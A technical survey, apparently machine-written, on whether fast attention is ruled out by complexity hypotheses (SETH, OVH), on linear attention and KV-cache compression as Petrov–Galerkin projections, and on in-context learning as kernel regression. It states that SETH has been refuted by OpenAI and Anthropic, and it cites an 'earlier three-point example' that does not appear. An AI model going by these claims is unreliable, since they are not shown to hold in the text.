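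A $k$-SAT formula is a list of clauses on $N$ true-or-false variables. Each clause requires at least one of $k$ conditions to hold, where each condition is that a particular variable is true or that it is false. The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments takes about $2^N$ steps. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for each $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ steps.

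SETH is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes OpenAI's algorithm, which solves $k$-SAT for every fixed $k$ in about $2^{O(N\log\log N/\sqrt{\log N})}$ steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $N$, so for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the running time is below $2^{\varepsilon N}$ once $N is large enough. Anthropic published its own refutation. A theorem of the form "assuming SETH, attention needs quadratic time" remains valid, but it no longer gives a reason to believe that attention needs quadratic time.

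The Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis (OVH) is about the problem of deciding, given two sets of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones in $d$ dimensions, whether some vector in one set and some vector in the other have no 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes $n^2d$ steps. Under OVH, for every $\delta>0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem in $n^{2-\delta}$ steps when $d = c\log n$.

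SETH implies OVH by a short construction that splits the $N$ variables of a formula into two halves and lists all $n=2^{N/2}$ assignments of each half. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if not. Two half-assignments together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives an example with $x_1, x_2$ in one half, $y_1, y_2$ in the other, and the clauses $x_1 \lor y_1$, $\lnot x_1 \lor y_2$ and $x_2 \lor \lnot y_1$. Setting $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true gives (1, 0, 0), which is orthogonal to the vector (0, 1, 1) from setting $y_1$ true and $y_2$ false. Setting both $y$ variables false gives (1, 1, 0), which is not orthogonal to (1, 0, 0) because neither half satisfies the first clause. An algorithm that finds orthogonal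 pairs in $n^{2-\delta}$ steps would therefore solve the formula in about $2^{(1-\delta/2)N}$ steps.

The construction does not work in reverse, so the new algorithms for $k$-SAT do not give a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors. One could describe a pair of vectors by $2\log_2n$ true-or-false variables, but whether the pair shares a 1 in a given position may depend on all of them, not on a fixed number $k$ of them.

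Most of the attention bounds survive for this reason. Huang and Chen note that the reductions by Alman and Song and by Gupta and colleagues pass through orthogonal vectors, so the bounds hold directly under OVH. They don't discuss the September result by Haverbeck and colleagues, but its proof also passes through orthogonal vectors. It reduces approximate closest pair to attention, and Haverbeck and colleagues describe Rubinstein's bound for closest pair as a deterministic reduction from $k$-SAT to orthogonal vectors followed by one from orthogonal vectors to closest pair. Without the first step, the proof starts from OVH. The result should therefore hold under the version of OVH used by Huang and Chen, which also covers randomised algorithms, although Haverbeck and colleagues state it only under SETH.

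### Does the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis still stand?

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that OVH was still open in November 2026. The best known algorithm for orthogonal vectors, by Abboud, Williams and Yu, takes $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$ time in $c\log n$ dimensions. Its advantage over comparing all pairs shrinks as $c$ grows, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

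The hypothesis has nevertheless lost much of its support, since SETH was the main reason to believe it. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) removed a second reason in November by refuting a conjecture about finding groups of fully connected points in generalised graphs. That conjecture had implied that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard in moderate (more than logarithmic) dimensions. Two other long-standing hypotheses, about finding three numbers that sum to zero and about shortest paths in networks, had been refuted in October. Fischer notes that all of these refutations used algebraic algorithms and that AI systems drove the work.

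The remaining evidence is partly the failure of direct attempts and partly proofs for restricted machines. Chukhin proves, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly $n^2$ gates to solve orthogonal vectors once the dimension is a large enough power of $\log n$. For circuits of depth three, he proves a quadratic lower bound on the number of wires when the dimension is logarithmic in $n$. But such circuits need exponential size even to decide whether a list of bits has an odd number of 1s, so they cannot carry out the algebra behind the recent refutations. The bounds therefore rule out simple combinatorial shortcuts but provide little evidence against algebraic ones.

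*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* proposes replacing SETH with an assumption about a special family of formulas. Under this assumption, deterministic algorithms need quadratic time for orthogonal vectors when the dimension can be as large as about $(\log n)^{2+\varepsilon}$. The attention bounds rely on hardness at dimension $c\log n$, so this assumption would not restore them in their current form. The impossibility of fast attention approximation with a guarantee is best treated as a well-motivated conjecture that a new algorithm for orthogonal vectors could undermine.

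### Typical inputs

Even if OVH is true, it concerns worst-case inputs. The closest-pair proof requires an algorithm that distinguishes a pair differing in $t$ positions from one differing in $(1+\varepsilon)t$ for every possible arrangement of the vectors. The queries and keys of a trained model need not form a hard arrangement. *Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) gives faster algorithms for average-case versions of both problems.

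Haverbeck and colleagues make the same distinction. Their theorems do not rule out algorithms that work well in practice or that have guarantees under assumptions about the data, but they imply that a fast method must exploit some structure in the data. Concentrated attention is not enough, but other properties might be. Low degrees of freedom make a small set of trained features accurate on average, and a high density of keys around each query makes sampling accurate. Methods that replace the keys with a few landmark vectors or a compressed set also need the keys to be arranged simply. In practice, a user must check that the property holds for the data at hand, and a method that passes on news articles may fail on source code or protein sequences.

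The bounds also allow speedups that matter in practice. A lower bound of $n^{2-o(1)}$ does not rule out an algorithm that takes $n^2/2^{\sqrt{\log_2n}}$ steps, which at 100,000 tokens would be about 17 times faster than comparing all pairs. Every bound here concerns reproducing softmax attention, so none of them limits a model trained from the start with another kernel.

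## Which linear attentions have been proved to be projection methods?

In 2021, Shuhao Cao proved that a linear attention without softmax can carry out a Petrov–Galerkin projection, a standard way of approximating functions in numerical analysis, if its matrices have particular values. The proof does not show that training finds those values, and the layer that people train omits a matrix inverse that the projection requires. Later attention models for differential equations use projection as a design idea, but their theorems concern other properties. The clearest exact projections are in methods that compress the stored keys of a softmax layer, because those methods compute the inverse.

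### Approximating a function by projection

Suppose we want to approximate a function $f$ by a combination $c_1q_1+\dots+c_rq_r$ of functions chosen in advance. Numerical analysts call the set of all such combinations the *trial space*. Finding the coefficients takes $r$ equations. A projection method obtains them from $r$ *test functions* $k_1,\dots,k_r$, by requiring that the error have zero inner product with each one:

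$$\Big\langle k_i,\;f-\sum_{j=1}^{r}c_jq_j\Big\rangle=0,\qquad i=1,\dots,r.$$

The inner product of two functions is the integral of their product, or a sum over grid points if we know the functions only there. With the sampled trial functions as the columns of a matrix $Q$ and the sampled test functions as the columns of $K$, the solution is

$$p=Q\,(K^{\top}Q)^{-1}K^{\top}f .$$

A *Galerkin* projection uses the trial functions as test functions, so $K=Q$. The result is then the function in the trial space closest to $f$, and $Q^{\top}Q$ is the *Gram matrix* of the trial functions, which holds their inner products. A *Petrov–Galerkin* projection uses different test functions. Its result is usually not the closest function, but for some equations it gives a more stable solution.

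For example, let $f=(2,1)$ and let the trial space contain the multiples of $(1,1)$. Galerkin projection gives $(1.5,1.5)$, the closest point. With the test function $(1,0)$, the projection is $(2,2)$, which matches $f$ in the first entry only. With $(1,-0.9)$, it is $(11,11)$, because that test function is almost orthogonal to $(1,1)$, so $K^{\top}Q$ is only 0.1 and dividing by it makes the projection very large. A useful Petrov–Galerkin method therefore needs a lower bound: for some fixed constant $c>0$, every trial function $q$ must have a nonzero test function $k$ with $\langle k,q\rangle \ge c\,\|k\|\,\|q\|$. By Céa's lemma, the projection's error is then at most a constant times the smallest error possible in the trial space.

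### Attention on sampled functions

*Choose a Transformer* (Cao, 2021) applied attention to partial differential equations, which relate a function's rates of change in space and time. The network learns from many solved examples to map one function, such as the initial state of a fluid, to another, such as its state at a later time. Each token is a grid point $x_i$ instead of a word.

So far, we have treated each row of the query matrix as the query of one token. Cao uses the columns instead. Column $j$ of $Q$ lists the values $q_j(x_1),\dots,q_j(x_n)$ of one learned function at all the grid points, and the columns of $K$ and $V$ are functions in the same way. Leaving out normalisation, the *Galerkin-type* attention layer computes

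$$\frac{Q\,(K^{\top}V)}{n}.$$

This is linear attention with the plain dot product as its kernel, divided by the number of tokens instead of the total weight.

On an evenly spaced grid over an interval of length one, the entry of $K^{\top}V/n$ for a key function $k_l$ and a value function $v_j$ approximates the integral of their product. If both functions equal $x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the integral is 1/3. Ten midpoints give 0.3325 and a hundred give 0.33333, so a model trained on a coarse grid can also run on a finer one. The $j$-th output function is then

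$$z_j(x)\approx\sum_{l=1}^{d}\Big(\int k_l(\xi)\,v_j(\xi)\,d\xi\Big)\,q_l(x).$$

The layer uses the integrals as coefficients to combine the columns of $Q$ into its output. If the $q_l$ are orthonormal and equal the $k_l$, the output is exactly the Galerkin projection of $v_j$. In general, when the columns of $Q$ and of $K$ are linearly independent, $QK^{\top}/n$ is a projection only if $K^{\top}Q/n$ is the identity matrix, a condition the layer does not enforce.

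Cao also tested a *Fourier-type* layer, $(QK^{\top})V/n$. The two products are equal, so the layers differ only in which matrices they normalise before multiplying and in running time, which is quadratic for the Fourier-type layer. Cao interprets this layer as an integral transform with a learned kernel.

### The missing Gram matrix

Let $Q=K$ have columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and let $v=(1,1)$. The columns span the plane, so projecting $v$ onto their span returns $v$. The table compares this projection with the attention product, leaving out the constant factor $1/n$.

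| Rule | Coefficients | Output | Output after applying the rule twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention product, $QK^{\top}v$ | 1, 2 | (3, 2) | (8, 5) |
| Each coefficient divided by its column's squared length | 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (3.5, 1.5) |
| Projection, with the full Gram inverse | 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two columns overlap, so the attention product counts their shared direction more than once. Dividing by the squared lengths corrects for the columns' lengths but not for their overlap. Only the full inverse gives $(1,0)$ a coefficient of zero, since $v$ lies entirely along $(1,1)$. Applying a projection a second time leaves its output unchanged, whereas the other two rules stretch the vector further with each application.

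Cao's layer handles this with layer normalisation, which standardises each token's vector and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Transformers usually apply it to the token vectors, but Cao applies it to the keys and values just before the product. The learned scales are the same at every grid point, so they act as a diagonal matrix, and Cao describes them as a way to approximate the inverse of a Gram matrix with little computation. The approximation is reasonable when the functions overlap little. In the example, a diagonal correction moves the output from $(3,2)$ only to $(2,1)$.

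### What Cao's theorem proves

The theorem concerns one input $y$, a matrix of $n$ tokens with $d$ entries each, where $n>d$ and the columns are linearly independent. The trial space $\mathbb Q_h$ contains the combinations of the columns of $Q$ and has dimension $r\le d$. The test space $\mathbb V_h$ comes from the columns of $V$, not those of $K$, and has dimension $d$. Let $b(v,q)$ be the inner product computed on the grid, and assume the lower bound

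$$\max_{v\in\mathbb V_h}\frac{|b(v,q)|}{\lVert v\rVert}\;\ge\;c\,\lVert q\rVert\quad\text{for every }q\in\mathbb Q_h .$$

For a target function $f$ whose best approximation in $\mathbb Q_h$ is $f_h$, Cao proves that there are weights for which an attention layer followed by a network applied to each token, written $g_\theta$, satisfies

$$\lVert f-g_\theta(y)\rVert\;\le\;\frac1c\,\min_{q\in\mathbb Q_h}\max_{v\in\mathbb V_h}\frac{|b(v,f_h-q)|}{\lVert v\rVert}+\lVert f-f_h\rVert .$$

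The proof has four steps.

1. The triangle inequality splits the error into $f-f_h$, which does not depend on the weights, and $f_h-g_\theta(y)$.
2. The lower bound replaces the size of $f_h-g_\theta(y)$ with its largest inner product with a test function, divided by $c$.
3. Minimising that largest inner product leads to a linear system. Let $M$ be the Gram matrix of the test functions, $B$ the matrix of inner products between trial and test functions, and $\zeta$ the inner products of the test functions with the target. The coefficients of the solution are
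$$\lambda=(BM^{-1}B^{\top})^{-1}BM^{-1}\zeta .$$
The inverse exists because the lower bound gives $B$ full rank.
4. Up to a constant, $B$ is a product of columns of $Q$ and $V$, so the solution has the form $\tilde Q(\tilde K^{\top}\tilde V)\zeta$. Here $\tilde Q$ contains the columns of $Q$, $\tilde K$ contains the same columns multiplied by $(BM^{-1}B^{\top})^{-1}$, and $\tilde V=VM^{-1}$. Each is $y$ times some matrix, so an attention layer can produce it.

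Cao took the first part of the argument from finite element methods for slow viscous flow, where the two spaces describe velocity and pressure.

Since $f_h$ belongs to $\mathbb Q_h$, we can choose $q=f_h$, which makes the first term of the bound zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that some weights achieve the smallest error possible in the trial space. For a single target, this doesn't require attention. $f_h$ is a combination of the columns of $Q$, so one linear map applied separately to each token also produces it. The proof adds an explicit construction in which an attention product performs the projection.

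The recipe computes $M$ and $B$ from the input $y$, so the matrices that produce $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ change with $y$, whereas a trained layer uses the same matrices for every input. The theorem does not show that one set of weights projects correctly for all inputs, or that gradient descent finds weights close to the recipe. Cao presents it as a result about what the architecture can represent.

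The constant $c$ drops out of the bound, but it still matters for stability because a small $c$ magnifies errors in the coefficients, as in the $(11,11)$ example. Cao argues that $c$ does not shrink as the grid becomes finer, and that this argument fails if a softmax normalises the keys over the tokens. Softmax attention may still approximate functions well, since the failure is only a limit of this proof.

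The theorem also does not apply to text generation, because a causal mask gives each token its own coefficients, computed from the tokens so far. The output is then not a fixed combination of the columns of $Q$, so it is not a projection onto their span.

### Experiments on differential equations

Cao compared the layers on three problems. The first maps the initial state of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion, to its state at time 1. The second uses the Darcy flow equation to predict the pressure of a fluid in a porous material from the material's permeability. The third recovers the permeability from noisy pressure data. The baseline is the Fourier Neural Operator, which works with the frequency components of its input and was then the leading method. All the attention models below use Cao's placement of layer normalisation. Errors are relative errors in percent.

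| Model | Burgers, 8,192 points | Darcy flow, 211 × 211 grid | Reversed Darcy, 1% noise | Training steps per second, Burgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier Neural Operator | 0.42 | 1.42 | 13.69 | – |
| Softmax attention | 0.13 | 0.96 | 3.12 | 5.0 |
| Linear attention with two softmaxes | 0.12 | 0.97 | 3.54 | 12.7 |
| Fourier-type, $(QK^{\top})V/n$ | 0.11 | 0.92 | 2.69 | 6.1 |
| Galerkin-type, $Q(K^{\top}V)/n$ | 0.10 | 0.84 | 2.73 | 27.2 |

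The Galerkin-type layer was at least as accurate as softmax on all three problems, so softmax is unnecessary for these tasks. On Burgers' equation, it also trained about five times faster and used 2.4 GB of memory instead of 18.4 GB. The comparison with the Fourier Neural Operator (FNO) on Darcy flow depends on training, as the original FNO paper reported an error of 1.09% with its own schedule.

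Normalisation mattered as much as the change of kernel. With ordinary layer normalisation, the Galerkin-type layer's error on Burgers' equation was 0.27%, worse than softmax at 0.20%. Moving the normalisation to the keys and values cut the error to 0.10%. On Darcy flow, where the data were already normalised, the same change made almost no difference. Cao also initialised each of the three learned matrices close to a small multiple of the identity, which improved accuracy by up to 50% in some tasks.

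These results are consistent with the projection view, but we can't tell from a low prediction error whether any layer computes a projection. The models were also sensitive to noise. On the reversed Darcy problem, a model trained on clean data had an error of 19% when the test data contained 1% noise.

### Later attention models for differential equations

*Transolver* (2024) groups grid points into a small number $M$ of "slices". A softmax gives each point $M$ weights that sum to one, which describe how strongly it belongs to each slice. The layer averages the points' values within each slice, runs ordinary softmax attention among the $M$ averages, and then mixes the results for each point using that point's weights.

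Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Transolver is a Linear Transformer*, showed that Transolver's attention is linear attention with an extra step in the middle, attention among the slices. The query features of a point are its slice weights, and its key features are the same weights divided by each slice's total. They found that removing the extra step improved accuracy in most cases. Their own model, LinearNO, omits it and learns separate weights for queries and keys. The table gives relative errors in percent on six standard problems in fluid and solid mechanics.

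| Model | Airfoil | Pipe | Plasticity | Navier–Stokes | Darcy flow | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao's Galerkin Transformer | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 14.01 | 0.84 | 2.40 |
| Transolver | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 8.82 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| LinearNO | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 6.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LinearNO also used 40% fewer parameters than Transolver on average and 36% less computation.

Transolver's slicing is an exact projection if each point belongs entirely to one slice and the layer skips the attention among slices. Every point then receives the average of its slice, which is the Galerkin projection onto functions that are constant on each slice. Because the slices do not overlap, the Gram matrix is diagonal, with the number of points in each slice as its entries. The layer divides by these numbers, which applies the Gram inverse. When the memberships are soft, the slices overlap and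 the layer no longer projects. If every point has equal weights for all slices, every point receives the same overall average. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Transolver's weights tend towards this uniform pattern on some problems, and they suspect that using the same weights for queries and keys causes it.

The theorems in these papers are about integrals. *Transolver* proves that its layer approximates a learnable integral over the domain. Hu and colleagues prove that as the number of randomly placed grid points grows, LinearNO's output converges to an integral of the values against a learned kernel. This makes the output insensitive to the choice of grid, but almost any continuous kernel has such a limit, so the theorem does not show that the layer is a projection.

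Two papers describe their designs in Petrov–Galerkin terms. *From Basis to Basis* (2026) uses Gaussian bumps with learned centres and widths as trial functions and learned Gaussian windows as test functions. *Physics Transformer* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the domain into patches and uses learned functions to turn the sampled field in each patch into a few tokens. Attention first connects tokens of the same kind across patches, then the different tokens within each patch. A second set of learned functions turns the tokens back into a field. The model can predict values at new points from the stored tokens without rerunning the attention.

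Sun and colleagues describe their encoding functions as a test space, their decoding functions as a trial space, and the attention between them as a learned operator from one space to the other. They credit the idea to Cao and call it an interpretation. The encoder multiplies the values by the test functions without a Gram inverse, so the description is an analogy. It still led to a model with leading accuracy on problems up to industrial three-dimensional flows.

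### Approximating the softmax matrix

Other methods keep softmax attention and approximate its $n\times n$ matrix of weights by one of low rank. *MonarchAttention* (Yaras, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known examples from 2020 and 2021. Linformer multiplies the key and value matrices by learned matrices that mix tokens, leaving a short list of combined keys and values. Nyströmformer uses the Nyström method, which reconstructs a matrix from a sample of its rows and columns. The sampled queries and keys serve as landmarks for the rest.

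Linformer's learned matrices are "projections" only in the loose sense that they shorten the list of keys and values. Because the softmax is nonlinear, attending to a combined key differs from combining the attention to the original keys. For a query of 1 and keys 0 and 2 at temperature 1, the average of the two kernel values is $(1+e^2)/2\approx4.19$, but the kernel value of the average key is $e\approx2.72$.

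A low-rank matrix is also a poor substitute for the attention matrix in a model trained with softmax. Yaras and colleagues point out that many trained attention matrices are strongly diagonal, because tokens attend mostly to themselves and their neighbours. In the extreme case the matrix is the identity. The best rank-64 approximation to a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix misses 93.6% of its sum of squared entries, whatever landmarks are chosen.

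MonarchAttention uses a different family of matrices. A Monarch matrix is, after reordering its rows, a grid of blocks that each have rank one. It takes only about $n\sqrt n$ numbers to store, yet the family includes the identity. Softmax weights are the probabilities that maximise the average score plus the entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are. Yaras and colleagues maximise the same quantity over Monarch matrices, alternating between the two factors of each block. They call the result an approximate projection of the softmax matrix onto the Monarch family, meaning a close member of that family. This kind of projection involves no trial or test functions. At 16,000 tokens, the method ran 8.2 times as fast as a leading implementation of exact softmax attention.

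### Projecting onto a few stored keys

The Nyström method is an exact projection if we apply it to the exponential kernel before the softmax normalises the weights. Each key $k$ defines a function of the query, $\exp(q\cdot k/\tau)$, and in the kernel's Hilbert space the inner product of the functions of two keys $k$ and $k'$ is $\exp(k\cdot k'/\tau)$. We can therefore keep a small number $r$ of the keys, use the span of their functions as the trial space, and project the function of every other key onto it. The Gram matrix contains only the kernel values between the kept keys, so it is $r\times r$ and inverting it takes little compute.

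For example, suppose the keys 0, 1 and 2 have values 0, 2 and 4, the temperature is 1, and only the keys 0 and 2 are kept. The projection replaces the middle key's function, $e^{q}$, with $0.881+0.119\,e^{2q}$. This splits the middle key's value and its weight in the denominator between keys 0 and 2 in the proportions 0.881 and 0.119. The stored weighted values become 1.76 for key 0 and 4.24 for key 2, and their weights in the denominator become 1.88 and 1.12.

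| Query | Exact attention | Middle key dropped | Middle key projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.15 | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.70 |

The projection's error has zero inner product with each kept key's function, which in this Hilbert space means the error is zero at queries 0 and 2. Between the kept keys, the approximation is close but not exact.

*WildCat* (Schröder and Mackey, 2026) chooses the kept keys one at a time at random, with probability proportional to the squared length of the part of each key's function that the keys already kept cannot reproduce. For fixed $r$, choosing $r$ keys this way takes time proportional to $n$.

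Schröder and Mackey also bound how many keys are enough. Let $H$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of keys, and $T$ any simpler matrix such that $H-T$ is positive semidefinite. The expected error in $H$, measured by its largest eigenvalue, is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$r\;\ge\;\operatorname{rank}(T)\,\log\frac{\lVert H\rVert}{\varepsilon}+\operatorname{tr}(H-T)\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-\frac1{\lVert H\rVert}\Big).$$

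For bounded inputs, the WildCat paper takes $T$ from the Taylor series of the exponential and shows that the error in the attention output falls like $n^{-\sqrt{\log\log n}}$ with a nearly linear-time algorithm. This is eventually faster than any fixed power of $1/n$, but the exponent grows extremely slowly, from about 1.56 at 100,000 tokens to 2 at around $5\times10^{23}$. The Taylor argument is also weak for ordinary attention heads, because with 64-dimensional keys, cutting the series at degree 3 gives a matrix whose rank can be as high as 47,905. The general bound can be much better if the keys lie close to a simpler set. WildCat outperformed five other methods for compressing stored keys and values on 13 long-context language tasks.

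Serret and Grigori showed that WildCat and several related methods are all Petrov–Galerkin projections. Attention divides the weighted sum of values by the total weight, and both are linear in the query's features. Each method projects both onto the trial space of the kept keys, and the methods differ in their test functions.

| Method | How it chooses the kept keys | Test functions |
|---|---|---|
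| GAIM | One at a time, where the current error is largest | The functions of the kept keys |
| Q-DAIM | Keys that best cover the range of the map from queries to outputs | The functions of the kept keys, projected onto that range |
| Least squares | Any of these rules | The functions of all the keys |
| WildCat | At random, favouring keys that are badly represented so far | The functions of the kept keys, each divided by a constant |

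GAIM and Q-DAIM are Serret and Grigori's own methods. GAIM is a Galerkin projection because its test and trial functions are the same. WildCat would also be a Galerkin projection if it didn't first divide the keys by a factor and multiply the queries by the same factor. This rescaling leaves exact attention unchanged and makes the kernel matrix of the keys easier to approximate, but it makes the test functions differ from the trial functions. As a result, WildCat is exact at scaled copies of the kept keys rather than at the kept keys themselves.

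This classification is exact because it is algebraic, but it guarantees less about the attention output than about the numerator and denominator. The projected denominator can be zero or negative, which makes the output useless. Serret and Grigori's bound on the output error divides by this denominator, and they call the bound rudimentary. WildCat limits the error by clipping every output to the range of the stored values.

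Choosing a test space also matters less in practice than choosing the keys. Serret and Grigori compressed the stored context of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and tested it on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks. At a compression setting of 25%, Q-DAIM kept 87.1% of the uncompressed model's score, slightly more than GAIM or WildCat's key selection. A smaller error in the attention output did not reliably give a better score. Q-DAIM's choice of keys was best even without the projection, when the chosen keys kept their original values.

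## Do trained transformers perform kernel regression on their context?

Researchers have constructed weights and prompts that make a transformer perform kernel regression on the examples in its prompt. Training can also produce this behavior in a simple case. When a single softmax head is trained on regression tasks, the best weights make it a Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a bandwidth suited to those tasks. The evidence that large language models do the same on real prompts is much weaker. Most of it comes from a 2023 study of one model, and some of that study's numbers are inconsistent. A rival explanation is that each layer takes a step of gradient descent. For one layer of linear attention, the two explanations give the same formula.

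Both try to explain *in-context learning*, in which a trained model uses examples in its prompt to predict a new case without changing its weights. In the regression version, the prompt contains pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a query $x$, and the model must predict the response at $x$.

### Networks built to compute the estimator

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study a network with one softmax head whose weights are random and never trained. They control it with a *soft prompt*, a list of vectors that precede the query and need not correspond to words. The soft prompt has one vector $p_i$ per example, chosen so that its value is $y_i$ and its score against a query $x$ is

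$$\frac{x\cdot x_i}{h^2}-\frac{|x_i|^2}{2h^2}+\beta .$$

If $x$ has $D$ entries, these conditions are $D+2$ linear equations for $p_i$. With random Gaussian weights, they have a solution with probability 1 if the network's vectors have at least $D+2$ entries. The score equals $-|x-x_i|^2/2h^2$ plus terms that are the same for every example, so the softmax weights each example in proportion to a Gaussian function of its distance from $x$. The term $-|x_i|^2/2h^2$ cancels the extra weight that softmax attention gives to long keys.

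In the earlier three-point example, with observations at 0, 1 and 3 and bandwidth 1, the scores for the query 1 are 0, 0.5 and −1.5 when $\beta=0$. Softmax turns them into the shares 0.348, 0.574 and 0.078, the same as in the calculation by hand. The query also attends to itself, and a large $\beta$ reduces the effect of this on the prediction. If the query's own score and value were 0, attending to itself would lower the prediction from 1.459 to 1.08 with $\beta=0$, but only to 1.456 with $\beta=5$.

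To bound the error, Hsu and Lai assume that the examples are uniform random points on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface, that the noise in the responses is bounded, and that the target function satisfies $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L|x-x'|^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha\le1$. Setting $h=n^{-1/(2\alpha+d)}$ then gives a mean squared error that shrinks like $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the *minimax* rate, the best that any method can guarantee over all such functions. The exponent depends on the surface's dimension $d$, not on $D$. With $\alpha=1$, halving the error takes about 4 times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. However, $\beta$ must grow with $n$, so the lengths of the soft-prompt vectors grow in proportion to $n^{2/(2\alpha+d)}$.

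The theorem is little evidence about trained models because it needs only an untrained head. Part of the computation also happens outside the network, since someone who knows the weights must solve the equations for the soft prompt.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, instead start from the raw pairs and construct a five-layer transformer that computes the Gaussian estimator exactly. The first four layers, which use a ReLU in place of the softmax, compute the squared distance from the query to each example, and the last layer takes the softmax average. The same weights work for every function and every set of points, but only for one prompt length and one bandwidth. The construction uses up to $nD$ heads per layer, or 96 for 32 examples in three dimensions.

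Shen and colleagues then bound the error of the network that best fits $\Gamma$ training tasks, each with noiseless responses:

$$C_1\,nD^3\sqrt{\frac{\log(nD\Gamma)}{\Gamma}}+C_2\,n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}(\log n)^{1+3d/2}.$$

The first term is the error from learning from finitely many tasks, and the second is the error of kernel regression itself. For 100 examples with 10 entries each on a two-dimensional surface, and $\alpha=1$, the first term falls below the second only at around $10^{12}$ tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof relies on the best-fitting network doing at least as well on the training tasks as the constructed one, so it guarantees accuracy but doesn't show that the trained network computes a kernel average.

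### The bandwidth a softmax head learns

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, work out what a single softmax head learns. They fix its values to be the responses, so its prediction is

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i\exp(x_i^{\top}Mx)}{\sum_i\exp(x_i^{\top}Mx)},$$

and training chooses only $M$, the product of the key and query matrices. In the simplest case the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. The best $M$ is then a multiple $w$ of the identity, and the head is a Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson estimator with $h^2=1/w$ (for positive $w$). Training on many tasks thus amounts to choosing a bandwidth.

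The best bandwidth depends on the steepness $L$ of the target functions, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the number of examples $n$ through $\Lambda=nL^2/\sigma^2$. For functions made of two linear pieces that meet at a crease, Collins and colleagues prove that $w$ lies between $\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ and $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$, up to constants, where $d$ is now the number of entries in $x$. The best window is narrower for steeper functions and more examples, and wider for more noise.

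Roughly balancing bias and variance suggests the upper end of this range. A fraction of about $h$ of the queries lie within $h$ of the crease, where the squared bias is about $L^2h^2$, so the crease adds about $L^2h^3$ to the average error. The sphere's surface has $d-1$ dimensions, so the variance is about $\sigma^2/(nh^{d-1})$. Setting the crease's error equal to the variance gives $1/h^2\approx\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$. In five dimensions, ten times as many examples would then make the window about 28% narrower.

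In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, the size of the learned $M$ changed with steepness, noise and prompt length as the theory predicts. Heads trained on linear, creased or cosine functions did about equally well on all three kinds when the training and test functions were equally steep. Heads tested on cosines of steepness 1 did much worse if they had been trained on cosines ten times flatter or steeper. The heads therefore learned little about the functions beyond how quickly they tend to change.

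Statisticians ordinarily choose the bandwidth from the data at hand. The head instead learns its bandwidth from its training tasks and keeps it when a prompt contains a much steeper function. A full transformer could do better, for example by using earlier layers to lengthen a query, which narrows the window.

The head can also learn which directions matter. Collins and colleagues consider linear functions that depend on only $k$ directions of the input. Among symmetric matrices of bounded size, the best $M$ ignores all other directions if there is no noise or the prompt has only two examples. The regression then takes place in $k$ dimensions instead of $d$, so it needs far fewer examples. In experiments with 10 input dimensions, 2 of them relevant, softmax heads learned the relevant directions even for quadratic and cosine functions, while linear attention did not.

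Linear attention without a denominator cannot learn a bandwidth, because rescaling $M$ multiplies every weight by the same factor. Its prediction is also a linear function of the query with no intercept. On the creased functions, its error therefore stays at least proportional to $L^2$ for any $M$ and any prompt length.

All these theorems cover one layer, and they describe the weights with the lowest loss, not the course of training. For deeper networks, Shen and colleagues trained transformers on smooth functions on a sphere and compared the last layer's attention weights with the Gaussian $\exp(-|x-x_i|^2)$. The average correlation was 0.86 with 4 examples and 0.67 with 32. This is modest support, because any weights that fall with distance correlate with a Gaussian, and with four examples a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Part of the decline may come from using the same Gaussian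 at every prompt length, even though the best window narrows as examples are added.

### A learned basis instead of a window

Accurate in-context regression does not require a smoothing window. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, study a deep feed-forward network that turns each input into $N$ features $\varphi(x)$, followed by one layer of linear attention. The prediction is

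$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\varphi(x_i)^{\top}\Gamma\,\varphi(x),$$

where $\Gamma$ is now a learned matrix. This is a series estimator: it writes the unknown function as a combination of $N$ basis functions and estimates the coefficients from the prompt. In the proof, $\Gamma$ is close to the inverse of the features' average Gram matrix. Cao's attention layer lacks this inverse, but here one fixed matrix can supply it because the inputs in every prompt come from the same distribution.

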